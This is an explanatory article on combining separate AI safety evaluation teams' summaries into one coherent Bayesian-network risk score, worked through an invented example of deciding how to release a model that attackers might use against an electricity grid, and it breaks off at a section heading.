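# Combining separate AI safety evaluations in one Bayesian network: when teams can share only summaries and still get a coherent risk score

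## What the teams hold and what a coherent risk score is

An integrating decision support system is a statistical method for combining the judgements of several groups of experts, each responsible for one part of a problem, into a single score for each possible course of action. Each group keeps its data and analysis private and sends a few agreed numbers to a coordinator, the person or body that calculates the score from them. Statisticians at the University of Warwick and elsewhere developed the theory with nuclear emergencies and food policy in mind. They proved that, under stated conditions, the result is the score a single consistent reasoner would compute.

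Assessing a dangerous AI capability poses a similar problem, since the evidence about one risk is often spread across several groups. The proofs do not depend on the subject matter. But the method was not designed for AI evaluators, and whether they meet its conditions is an empirical question.

### Three teams and one decision

Take a developer that has trained a new AI model and must decide how to release it. The worry is that a hostile group will use the model to bring down an electricity grid. A capability team tests what the model can do when nothing holds it back. A safeguards team attacks the refusals, filters and account checks that stand between users and those abilities. A threat team studies who would want to misuse the model and how hard they would try. ("Team" here covers any group that answers for one part of the assessment, inside the developer or outside it; the statistical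 papers say "panel".)

No single team's findings determine the risk. A model that can plan a grid attack may do little damage if its safeguards are good, and an unreliable filter matters less if the model's abilities are weak. The developer has one decision to make, so it wants an overall risk score, which is the probability of the harm or the expected loss, computed from all the teams' reports.

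Each team has reasons not to give all its evidence to one analyst. Attackers could use a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards. Test questions stop being useful once they leak into training data, and a threat team may rely on sources who spoke in confidence.

Something like this division already exists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evidence about both capabilities and "mitigations", its word for safeguards. Contracts limit what outside evaluators may pass on. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. To review Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was published with redactions, METR (2026) read an unredacted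 copy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the Anthropic report it assessed, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

This kind of access can be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A trusted assessor who can see and understand all the evidence can do the whole calculation without a special method, but the problem becomes difficult when no one can fill that role.

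### Probabilities and the network that joins them

Here, a probability measures how strongly a team believes, given its evidence, that something will happen, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). Teams can't measure the probability of an attack next year as a frequency, because the year happens only once. A team that gives an attack a probability of 0.10 finds it about as credible as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten at random.

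A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has happened. For example, the safeguards team can judge how likely an attacker would be to get through, even though it has no view on whether anyone will attack. The probability that a group attacks and gets through is the probability that it attacks times the probability that it gets through if it attacks.

A Bayesian network organises many such judgements in a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The developer's problem needs only three variables, all concerning the first year after release. "Attempt" means that a hostile group seriously tries to use the model against the grid (at most one is assumed to do so). "Bypass" means that the group gets the model's help despite the safeguards. "Harm" means that the attack then succeeds.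 One arrow runs from attempt to bypass and another from bypass to harm. The figures here and below are invented.

| Event | Team that answers for it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Threat | 0.10 |
| Bypass | Safeguards | 0.20 if there is an attempt, 0 if not |
| Harm | Capability | 0.05 if there is a bypass, 0 if not |

The probability of harm is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. The same tables give the probabilities of the other three outcomes: no attempt (0.90), an attempt that the safeguards stop (0.08), and a bypass followed by a failed attack (0.019). All four probabilities add up to 1, as they must if exactly one outcome will happen.

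Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The diagram has no arrow from attempt to harm, so anyone who accepts it agrees that an attempt leads to harm only through a bypass. Someone who thinks attackers might cause harm without the model, and who wants to count that harm too, needs to add that arrow and use a bigger table for harm.

### Events and parameters

Whether a particular group gets through next year is an event, which will either happen or not. The rate at which attempts of this kind succeed against these safeguards underlies the 0.20, but nobody knows that rate exactly. An unknown rate or probability like this in a team's part of the network is a parameter, and the team holds beliefs about parameters as well as events. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015), which sets out the theory, uses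 Y for events and other measurable outcomes and θ (theta) for parameters. In its smallest example, Y records whether a foodstuff has become poisonous and whether quality controls would catch it, and θ contains the probabilities of those outcomes.

Suppose the safeguards team thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30. For one attempt, only the average matters, and that is 0.20, the figure in the table. If two separate groups try, the probability that both get through is 0.01 if the rate is 0.10 and 0.09 if it is 0.30, which averages to 0.05. Someone who had received only the 0.20 would have squared it and got 0.04. The difference comes entirely from the team's uncertainty about the rate, which the single figure leaves out.

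Teams also use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about a parameter as evidence comes in. Suppose the team runs one realistic trial and the safeguards hold. That result is 90% likely if the rate is 0.10 and 70% likely if it is 0.30, so the team's belief in the two rates shifts from equal to a ratio of 90 to 70. The team now puts about 56% on the lower rate and 44% on the higher, and its average falls from 0.20 to just under 0.19.

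### Expected loss

The developer needs more than the probability of harm to decide which safeguards to use. It can compare the options by expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion. Releasing the model with its present safeguards then carries an expected loss of 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million. Stricter safeguards would cut the probability of a bypass from 0.20 to 0.05 but would cost $12 million to run. They would lower the probability of harm to 0.00025 and the expected loss from an attack to $2.5 million, for a total of $14.5 million including the running cost. On these figures, the present safeguards are the better choice by $4.5 million.

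The statistical papers mostly speak of expected utility, where higher is better. The arithmetic is the same with the sign turned round.

### Coherence, and what happens without it

A risk score is coherent when it is consistent with one probability distribution and one measure of loss, as if a single reasoner held all the beliefs. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith, 2017) similarly defines a coherent choice as one that maximises expected utility for some utility and some probability distribution. In the paper's setting, both come from the experts' separate but connected models.

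Separate teams can easily lose this property. The threat team put the probability of an attempt at 0.10. Suppose the safeguards team, which also has evidence about attempts because it sees the accounts the developer blocks, puts it at 0.30. The score then depends on which probability the coordinator uses.

| Probability of an attempt | Present safeguards | Stricter safeguards | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
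| 0.10 (threat team) | $10 million | $14.5 million | Present |
| 0.30 (safeguards team) | $30 million | $19.5 million | Stricter |

So far the teams only disagree. Each row is coherent, and a sensible person could hold either. The probabilities become incoherent when both figures enter the same calculation, which can happen unnoticed if the coordinator pastes together finished reports. Suppose the coordinator takes the probability of a quiet year from the threat team (0.90) and the probabilities of the other three outcomes from the safeguards team's spreadsheet (0.24, 0.057 and 0.003). These add up to 1.20, but probabilities that cover every outcome must add up to 1. A coordinator who bet at those prices would pay $1.20 for four tickets, exactly one of which pays out $1, and would lose 20 cents whatever happened.

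Leonelli and his co-authors met the same problem in applied work on household food poverty in the English county of Warwickshire. Oil prices and the weather affect how much food farms grow, how it is transported and whether households can get it. If different panels are responsible for production, transport and access, each will bring its own forecast of oil prices and the weather. Leonelli and his co-authors ask how a system that allows contradictory forecasts could ever be "coherent and justifiable".

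A coherent score can still be wrong. If the threat team has badly misjudged the attackers, the score will reflect that mistake. Coherence gives the developer a score whose figures all belong to one stated set of beliefs, so a critic can find a wrong belief and see what changes when it is corrected. Separate teams can produce such a score only under certain conditions on what they agree on and how their uncertainties relate.

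### A probability of harm is not an index

Many public ratings of AI safety are composite indexes, which merge several measurements by formula into a number or a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six domains, with Anthropic on top and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing. It does not estimate the chance of harm.

A second index comes closer to looking like one. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most far-reaching general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice names four to put first: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard around those four. They took 1,188 items from 19 existing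 benchmarks, reworded them, set them in simulated workplaces, and graded how 18 models responded. The result is a safety score s, where higher is better. The dashboard merges it with a measure of the model's general capability, c, by a weighted geometric mean:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets the weight w with a slider. At w = 0 the score depends only on safe behaviour, and at w = 1 it depends only on capability, with less capable models scoring higher.

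Two invented models illustrate the effect. The first behaves better and is more capable (s = 80, c = 60) than the second (s = 60, c = 30). At w = 0 the first scores higher, 80 to 60. At w = 0.5 the second scores higher, about 65 to 57, and at w = 1 it scores higher by 70 to 40. The order switches at a weight of about 0.34, even though the evidence about the models stays the same. Emmerson and colleagues built the slider to expose this dependence on the weight, and they report that ratings and model ordering "can change substantially" as users move it.

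For any fixed weight, then, the index ranks models, and the score moves in the right direction, rising with better behaviour and falling with greater capability. But the score is not a probability, because the formula doesn't specify an event, a period of time or an attacker. In one view of the dashboard Anthropic's models score 73.5 for systemic risk. This does not mean there is a 26.5% chance of disaster, and multiplying 73.5 by $10 billion does not give an expected loss. If the threat team learned tomorrow that the only group interested in the grid had disbanded, the probability of harm in the network above would fall to nearly zero, but the index would not change. No record of future attacks could show that 0.34 was the right weight, because the weight expresses what a user cares about, whereas a long record of attempts could show that 0.10 was a poor estimate.

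Emmerson and colleagues write that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk and that aggregate scores invite overinterpretation. Their survey supports the second point. Of 21 people who explored the dashboard, 20 reported that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 reported that they understood what it does not represent. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but if people overrated their understanding, even fewer understood the score than these figures suggest. The benchmark results behind such an index could still be useful to a safeguards team as evidence about its own table.

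### Where the method came from

The theory grew out of RODOS (Real-time On-line Decision Support), a common European decision support system for nuclear emergencies that had the right components but combined them badly. Europe commissioned the system because governments had responded to the 1986 Chernobyl explosion with different and often conflicting measures, which confused the public and made the measures less effective.

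Different partners built the modules that made up RODOS. In *Uncertainty in RODOS*, Caminada, French and colleagues (2000) give the example of one team with a good model of how a radioactive plume spreads over flat land and another whose model handles hills. In an accident, the system would call whichever model suited the site. The modules ran in chains: one module predicted where the contamination would go, the next estimated what evacuation, sheltering or food bans would achieve, and a third ranked the options. Caminada and colleagues wanted each module to store a measure of its uncertainty in a form that all the others could read and use.

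In practice, the modules didn't match. Some were statistical, others used fuzzy logic (a way of reasoning with degrees of truth), and many gave a single answer with no uncertainty. Full integration would also have taken more computing than the project had available. So each module passed to the next what Smith and colleagues call "a single vector of means", a list of average values with no measure of their uncertainty. Jim Smith had worked on RODOS, and in the conference paper *Decision focused inference on networked probabilistic systems*, Smith, Barons and Leonelli recall that the people managing the crisis had to account for the uncertainty as best they could, using simple rules of thumb.

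A sample table of the system's output gives single figures for each strategy, without ranges. One strategy would relocate 706,000 people, avert 3,200 fatal cancers and cost 28 billion roubles; another would relocate 3,000, avert 380 and cost 14 billion. But a mean can omit information that the decision depends on. Suppose a plume will give a village a dose of either 2 or 14 units, with equal probability, and evacuation is worthwhile above 10. The mean dose is 8, so a module that receives only the mean will not recommend evacuation, even though there is a 50% chance that the dose will be high enough to justify it.

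Nuclear planners have since changed their practice. The European research project *CONFIDENCE*, whose results appeared in 2020, ran many simulations with slightly different starting conditions and carried the spread of results through the models of dispersion, dose and food chain. The successor system, JRODOS, is used operationally in more than 20 countries. The old practice persists in other fields. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) cites cases from climate modelling, air pollution, econometrics and epidemiology.

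An early attempt at something more principled came from military intelligence. *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 1996) describes building Bayesian networks to work out what kind of unit was at a given place on a battlefield, how long it would stay and where it would go next. The finished system would have thousands of variables, too many for anyone to grasp at once, so Mahoney and Laskey divided it into pieces. Each piece had to make sense to the expert who supplied it, and the pieces had to fit back together into "a complete and consistent probability model". The second requirement is coherence. Mahoney and Laskey were writing for an engineering team that would own the whole network and could fix the connections between its pieces.

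Smith and colleagues considered the case in which nobody owns the whole model. A single model of a nuclear emergency or a national food system would be enormous, and no one could vouch for all of it. It would also soon be out of date, because each group of experts keeps revising its own part. They proposed that the experts agree on the overall structure and then send only the quantities on which the expected utility depends. These are often a few averages, sometimes with measures of spread. Whether a summary is enough therefore depends on the calculation it is used for. The mean of 0.20 was enough for one attempt on the grid but not for two, and the modules in RODOS had passed on means without any rule for deciding when a mean was enough.

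## Agreeing on the variables, the network and who answers for each part

The teams have to settle what the coordinator will calculate before anyone sends a number. They need to agree on the options, the measure of loss, the variables and arrows, and which team to believe about each variable. Smith and colleagues call the first three agreements policy consensus, utility consensus and structural consensus. Together these form the shared structure, or "common-knowledge class", which every team accepts and knows the others accept.

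Barons, Wright and Smith, in *Eliciting Probabilistic Judgements for Integrating Decision Support Systems*, add that people outside a field must be prepared to adopt the responsible team's beliefs as their own. Everyone involved must also want to act as one group with a common goal. Many decision-making bodies work more like a court, where advocates argue for and against a policy. In such a body, the method can support only one side's case. A developer's own teams may well share a goal, but it is less clear that outside evaluators or rival developers would.

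### Why the numbers have to wait

In the food example from Smith and colleagues, one panel assesses contamination and another assesses quality controls. Suppose the first panel puts contamination at 10%, and the second reports that controls are inadequate 10% of the time. The public is in danger when both happen at once. That happens 10% of the time if controls fail in exactly the factories that have contamination, and never if they fail only in clean factories. The two figures are therefore compatible with any probability of danger from 0 to 10%.

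If the second panel had known that the coordinator needed the chance of failure *given* contamination, it could have reported that instead, and the coordinator could have multiplied the two panels' figures. This works only if the panels' uncertainties are unrelated, which needs a separate check. Smith and colleagues warn that without this preparation it may be formally impossible to combine the panels' outputs afterwards.

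### The options and the loss

The developer in the grid example has three options: release the model on the planned date with its present safeguards, delay release by six months, or release on the planned date with extra safeguards. Each team will have to report on each option, so small differences in wording matter. For example, "an incident within a year" needs a start date. If the year starts at release, the comparison leaves out the six months of delay, when nobody outside can misuse the model. If it starts on the planned release date, those months are counted, but any harm the delay merely postpones beyond the year is not. Either rule is defensible as long as all the teams use the same one. Here the year starts on the planned release date for every option.

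The measure of loss has to consist of things that someone could later check. Barons, Wright and Smith use the "clarity test", which a quantity passes if people could measure it without ambiguity. "The number whose quality of diet was low" fails the test, but the number of people treated for conditions that explicitly mention malnutrition, at named hospitals in a named region and year, would pass. When they worked with local government officers on food poverty, the UK had no direct measure of household food insecurity. The officers settled on educational attainment, health, social cohesion and cost, and then looked for records that could serve as proxies for each.

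At this stage the group only needs to list what it will measure. Barons and colleagues think it is often unwise to put values on these measures before mapping out the problem, because people tend to see which measures suit them only after discussing how the process works. For the grid, the list might include the number of customers without power, the cost of repairs, and what the developer loses by waiting.

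### The network for the grid example

The earlier network of attempt, bypass and harm showed how probabilities multiply, but it made the capability team answer for whether an attack succeeds. That also depends on the attackers and the grid's defences, which the capability team doesn't test. From here on, the example uses three variables that match what the teams study.

| Variable | Meaning | Arrows from | Owner |
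|---|---|---|---|
| A | With no safeguards in the way, and with any tools available during the year, the model can complete an agreed attack on a replica of a grid operator's network in at least nine runs out of ten | None | Capability team |
| B | A determined user, with an agreed level of skill, budget and time, gets the model to do this despite the safeguards | A | Safeguards team |
| H | During the year, attackers using the model's help cause a blackout above an agreed size | A and B | Threat team |

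The question of whether anyone attempts an attack now falls under H, along with whether the attempt works in the real world.

Some combinations are impossible by definition. A user can't obtain help that the model is unable to give, so B cannot happen without A, and H cannot happen without B. The shared structure can include these constraints. Three yes-or-no variables joined in this way would normally need seven probabilities for each option, but with the constraints three are enough: A, B given A, and H given both. The arrow from A to H is strictly redundant, because a bypass already implies the ability, but it is kept as a reminder of what the threat team has to assume. The definitions also exclude blackouts that attackers cause without the model, so a developer who wants to count those would have to redefine H.

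Barons and colleagues build their networks backwards from the loss. Here, they would first ask who can forecast H, and then what those people would need to know. The threat team would need to know whether a user could get the model's help, so B becomes a variable. The safeguards team would need to know whether the model has any dangerous help to give, so A becomes another. They stop when the remaining inputs are known or too remote to affect the choice between options. In practice, they go one level deeper than they need to avoid missing a connection.

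In this direction, the team receiving a figure decides what it must mean. Barons and colleagues consider this match "absolutely critical", because teams from different fields can easily misunderstand each other where their parts join. If the safeguards team normally reports the share of harmful prompts that a filter blocks, someone has to translate that into B, the chance that a determined user gets through, and the translation may need a small model of its own.

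### How precise a definition has to be

A definition is precise enough when two people who saw the same facts would agree on whether the event had happened. Experts often find the gaps only when they have to give a number. Barons, Wright and Smith describe a workshop on bees and other pollinators. They had already drafted a network, searched the literature and interviewed specialists, and an expert had spent the day before the workshop helping to refine the definitions. The eleven participants still asked for changes when they reviewed the definitions. The definition of a "supportive environment" changed from at least one hectare of open flowers to at least 15% semi-natural land, a measure their field uses more routinely.

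Teams can define variables precisely without dividing a risk into many small ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, discuss the trade-offs in how finely to divide a risk. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a particular test. But a list of them will leave out some routes to the same result, and experts judging the steps separately may each imagine a different attack, so their combined estimate describes no attack that could happen. Experts who estimate the whole outcome can allow for routes nobody has listed.

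The variables must be detailed enough to show what each option would change. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, advise giving a separate variable to anything the decision-maker might want to change. Extra safeguards act on B, so if the developer merged A and B into "the model is dangerous", the network could not show what those safeguards achieve.

### What to do about a disputed arrow

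A missing arrow is also an assumption, so Wilkerson and Smith turn each one into a question in everyday language. In a study of school breakfasts, they would ask whether knowing a school's absence rate would help predict its test results if we already knew how many of its pupils eat breakfast. This can prompt experts to notice that pupils who miss classes do worse in exams, so the network needs an arrow from absence rate to test results.

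The teams might disagree about a similar question for the grid. If we already know that a determined user could get through, does H still depend on which safeguards the developer has chosen? The threat team might say yes, because identity checks deter some attackers who could get past them. The safeguards team might doubt it.

When there is strong disagreement about an arrow, Barons, Wright and Smith keep it at first, because without it the threat team has nowhere to record a difference. If the arrow turns out to be unnecessary, the team can enter the same probability for every option and has lost only some time. If everyone agrees that any effect would be weak, the teams leave the arrow out to keep the network manageable and reconsider it later. Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, report that further rounds of discussion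 usually resolve a dispute. If they don't, the coordinator can usually find out whether the arrow matters with a sensitivity analysis, varying the disputed effect to see whether the result changes.

In the earlier grid example, the stricter safeguards would cost $12 million to run even if they deterred every attacker, while the present ones carry an expected loss of $10 million. The present safeguards would therefore remain the better choice either way, and the teams could stop arguing about the disputed arrow. If a successful attack cost $14 billion instead of $10 billion, the present safeguards would carry an expected loss of $14 million, against $15.5 million for the stricter ones with no deterrence and $12 million with complete deterrence. The choice could then depend on the disputed arrow, and it would be worth paying for evidence about it.

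### When an event tree suits better

An event tree shows possible events in order, with a branch for each outcome. It suits processes in which one outcome rules out everything that would otherwise follow. Wilkerson and Smith give the example of people applying for food benefits in the United States. They first drew a network, but nobody could sensibly supply one of the probabilities it needed, which was the probability that an application is accepted given that the person decided not to apply. A tree avoids this problem because the modeller does not draw the impossible branch, as *Constructing a Chain Event Graph from a Staged Tree* (2020) explains.

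The grid example is a little like this, but ruling out the impossible combinations of A, B and H handles it, and a network with so few variables stays readable. The case for a tree is stronger when the options lead to different later choices. Suppose "delay" meant running more tests for six months and then deciding again, with new safeguards available if the results were bad. The other two options would have no second decision. According to *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems* (2015), influence diagrams, which are networks with decisions added, are not well suited to such problems. In the example, "delay" just means releasing the same model six months later, so a network is enough.

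The teams can also mix the two, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues do by putting small event trees inside a larger Bayesian network. The trees represent the steps of an attack, and the network represents causes that several steps share. The theory behind the combined score doesn't depend on the choice, since Smith and colleagues extend it to structures that cannot be written as ordinary tables.

### One owner for every variable

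In the UK food system, Barons and colleagues divide the variables among the panels so that each variable belongs to exactly one of them. The other panels defer to the owner's model and reasoning. Under this rule, the earlier dispute over the probability of an attempt would go to the threat team. The safeguards team could pass on what it has learned from blocked accounts, but it would not send the coordinator a rival figure. (Sometimes two teams have good reason to judge the same variable, and that needs different treatment.)

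The rule is harder to follow when a variable is hidden inside two teams' models. Barons and colleagues give the example of flooding, which can disrupt both food production and distribution. Separate assumptions about floods would cause the same incoherence as rival forecasts of oil prices. Their remedy is to move flood risk from both models to a separate panel, whose probabilities the production and distribution panels then use as an input.

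The attackers' skill could cause the same problem for the grid. Suppose half of the hostile groups are skilled. A skilled group has a 0.4 chance of getting past the safeguards and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of causing a blackout. An unskilled group has no chance of either. If each team averages over skill before reporting, each will report 0.2, and the coordinator will multiply these to get 0.04. The correct score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, twice as high. The coordinator's score is wrong even though the teams held identical beliefs about the attackers, because the groups that get past the safeguards are also the ones that can cause a blackout.

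One solution is to make skill a variable, owned by the threat team, with arrows to both later events. Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend treating attackers' skill as a common cause in this way. The grid example uses a simpler approach, fixing the skill, budget and time of the "determined user" in the definition of B. The threat team then has to judge how many real groups meet that standard.

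### From test results to a reported probability

Once the capability team knows which exercises the model can solve, it still has to estimate how likely A is. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried one way of turning test results into a probability. They chose the step in a cyberattack on a large company where a criminal group develops and deploys its malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%, and the researchers wanted to know how much a language model would raise it.

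The test results came from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Murray and colleagues picked five, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts to suppose it was the hardest task the model could solve and estimate the group's chance of success with that model. They told the experts to assume the group already had access to the model's abilities, which separates ability from safeguards, much as A and B do.

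The workshop lasted two hours and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the pollinator workshop had also used. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The discussion was for sharing evidence and clarifying wording, and the experts did not have to agree. Murray and colleagues then averaged the revised estimates.

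They had invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted. Two of these could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two experts who had misread the question. The published answers for the three harder puzzles come from only five people, split between two discussion groups. These are the average revised estimates in each group:

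| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Overall, the study put the chance of success at 30–35% with the leading models of late 2024, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such hard problems. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy to be much evidence about real malware work, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively.

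By the end, the members of each group mostly agreed with one another. On the hardest puzzle, Group A's three estimates ranged from 70% to 75%, and both of Group B's were 38%. A capability team that had consulted only Group B would have reported 38% and appeared very sure of it. Agreement within one discussion is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty is small. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

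The fuller method that followed asks each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to these answers. A team could calculate a mean and a variance from such a curve and send them to a coordinator. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found in a companion study with nine experts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, that estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. This suggests that the threat team's part of the grid network will often be the least certain, since H depends on how many groups try and how often.

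None of this work tests separate teams. In the fuller method, the same experts estimate every part of a risk model, partly because judging one part helps them judge the next. Separate teams would lose that advantage and depend more on written definitions.

### Where the agreements break down

Some of the trouble comes from common words. Participants in the pilot asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and whether the model had one attempt or several. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts will usually fail if it gets one try, but has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. One evaluator could therefore truthfully report that the model can do the task and another that it can't. The fuller method settled on success in more than nine attempts out of ten, but teams must still agree on what counts as an attempt. The capability team might count a run with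 ten tries as one attempt, while the safeguards team assumes that the developer will ban an account after the first try.

A team can also substitute a benchmark for the ability it was meant to measure. If the capability team defined A as a score above 80% on Cybench, it could report A with near certainty, but the doubt that divided the two groups would pass to the threat team, which is less qualified to judge what such a score means for a real attack. A should describe the real task, and the benchmark should count as evidence about A.

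How informative a test is about that task can depend on the result. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and rigorous. They discuss HonestCyberEval, a test that gives the model the sections of code containing the weaknesses it is supposed to find. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger because real attackers get no such hints.

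The other gap is a variable that nobody owns. In the malware pilot, experts asked how well defended the target was, how good the criminals were at using language models, and how long they had. These details were missing from the scenario, so each expert had to assume them. In the grid example, the defences of real grid operators could also end up without an owner. The capability team builds some defences into its replica, the threat team has others in mind when it judges H, and each may assume that the other has accounted for the difference. Before anyone reports, the teams can go through every assumption behind their figures and either write it into a definition or make it a variable with a named owner.

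## Working out which summaries to send and computing the score

Now that the variables are defined and each one is assigned to a team, the teams can estimate the probabilities in the grid network, but the definition of H has to change first. So far H has covered only blackouts that attackers cause with the model's help. Attackers can also succeed without it, and the developer wants to see how much the model adds to that risk. From here on, H means that attackers cause a blackout above the agreed size during the year, with or without the model.

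The capability team is unsure how far new tools will extend what the model can do. It puts the probability of A at 0.1 if they add little and at 0.5 if they add a lot. It thinks the two cases are equally likely, so its average is 0.30. The safeguards team puts the probability of B given A at 0.05 if its testers have found the important weaknesses and at 0.35 if they have missed one. It also thinks its two cases are equally likely, so its average is 0.20. The threat team puts the probability of a blackout at 0.05 if A and B both hold and at 0.01 otherwise. It treats these two figures as exact, which keeps the example small. All the numbers are invented, and they describe one option, releasing the model on the planned date with the present safeguards.

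Call the capability parameter a and the safeguards parameter b. If both were known, the yearly incident rate, meaning the probability of H, would be

rate = 0.01 + 0.04 × a × b

The 0.01 is the risk without the model's help, and the 0.04 is what that help adds. If learning one parameter would tell nobody anything about the other, these four combinations are equally likely:

| a | b | Yearly rate |
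|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0102 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.0114 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0110 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.0170 |

The overall risk score is the average of the four rates, 0.0124. The coordinator can compute it without the table, since 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0124. This calculation needs only four means, one from the capability team, one from the safeguards team and two from the threat team. If a blackout costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $124 million, of which the model accounts for $24 million.

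### Why the question comes first

Smith and colleagues call a system adequate when the coordinator can use what the teams send to calculate one unambiguous score for each option under every measure of loss the group has agreed to allow. A developer that wants to be able to change its measure of loss later therefore has to ask the teams for more information at the start.

The four means are enough to calculate the probability of a blackout. A regulator might instead ask how likely the yearly rate is to exceed 0.015. From the table, that probability is 25%, but a coordinator with only the means could not calculate it. The teams would have sent the same means if the capability team had been certain that a was 0.30 and the safeguards team certain that b was 0.20. The rate would then have been 0.0124, with no chance of exceeding 0.015.

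If the teams also sent variances, the coordinator still could not work out the chance of a rate above 0.015. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the capability team's is 0.04. Suppose that team thought a was 0, 0.3 or 0.6, with probabilities of 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. Its mean and variance would be the same as before, but the chance of a rate above 0.015 would be 11% instead of 25%. To answer a question like this, the coordinator generally needs each team's full distribution (every possible value with its probability) or a large random sample from it.

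A loss with squared terms falls in between. Suppose the developer regards a doubling of the yearly rate as four times as bad, so that its loss is proportional to the square of the rate:

rate² = 0.0001 + 0.0008 × a × b + 0.0016 × a² × b²

The coordinator now also needs the averages of a² and b², called second moments. A second moment equals the squared mean plus the variance, so it is 0.13 for the capability team and 0.0625 for the safeguards team. The average squared rate is then 0.000161. If the coordinator squared the score of 0.0124 instead, the result would be 0.000154, about 4.5% too low.

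That error is small, but the same mistake can reverse a decision. *Bayesian Decision Support in Complex Modular Systems* (Leonelli, 2015) gives an invented example about a nuclear accident in which one team forecasts how many people will have symptoms and another forecasts the financial cost. The loss is the number of people multiplied by the cost, and the cost rises with the number of people, so the loss contains the square of that number.

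| Option | Loss from means alone | Loss with uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 13 | 29 |
| Protective measures | 17.5 | 23.5 |

Protective measures have the lower expected loss when the first team sends its variances as well as its means, because the team is much less sure how many people would fall ill in an evacuation than under protective measures. If it sends only the means, evacuation looks better. The old RODOS practice of passing only means from module to module can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

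Many losses are not exact polynomials (sums of terms made only of powers and products). Volodina, Sonenberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Propagating moments in probabilistic graphical models with polynomial regression forms* that a few such terms may still approximate a loss well enough if it changes smoothly. The regulator's question has a sharp threshold at 0.015, so this approximation would not work well for it.

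The loss also determines what the teams have to agree on. In the food example from Smith and colleagues, one possible loss adds a penalty for contamination to a penalty related to quality controls. The coordinator then needs only each team's mean, however the two parameters are related. Another possible loss arises only when two events happen together, so the coordinator has to multiply the means, which is justified only if the teams accept a condition on how their parameters relate. The grid score also multiplies means and needs the same kind of condition.

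### Reporting the right probability

As with contamination and quality controls in the food example, an overall rate can't replace a conditional one. Suppose the safeguards team reports only that 20% of determined users get past the safeguards, without separating cases where the model is capable of the attack from cases where it isn't. A more capable model might be better at spotting a disguised request, or better at helping a user disguise one. The rate for a capable model could therefore be below or above 20%, and the score could be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.018.

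The safeguards team could also mistakenly report the overall probability of B. Because B can't happen without A, this is the joint probability of A and B. To calculate it, the safeguards team would have to use its own probability for A, although the capability team is supposed to supply that number. If the safeguards team put the probability of A at 0.5, it would report 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. A coordinator who took this for the probability of B given A would multiply it by 0.30 and get 0.03 instead of 0.06. The request to each team therefore has to name the condition as well as the event.

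### The algebra behind the list

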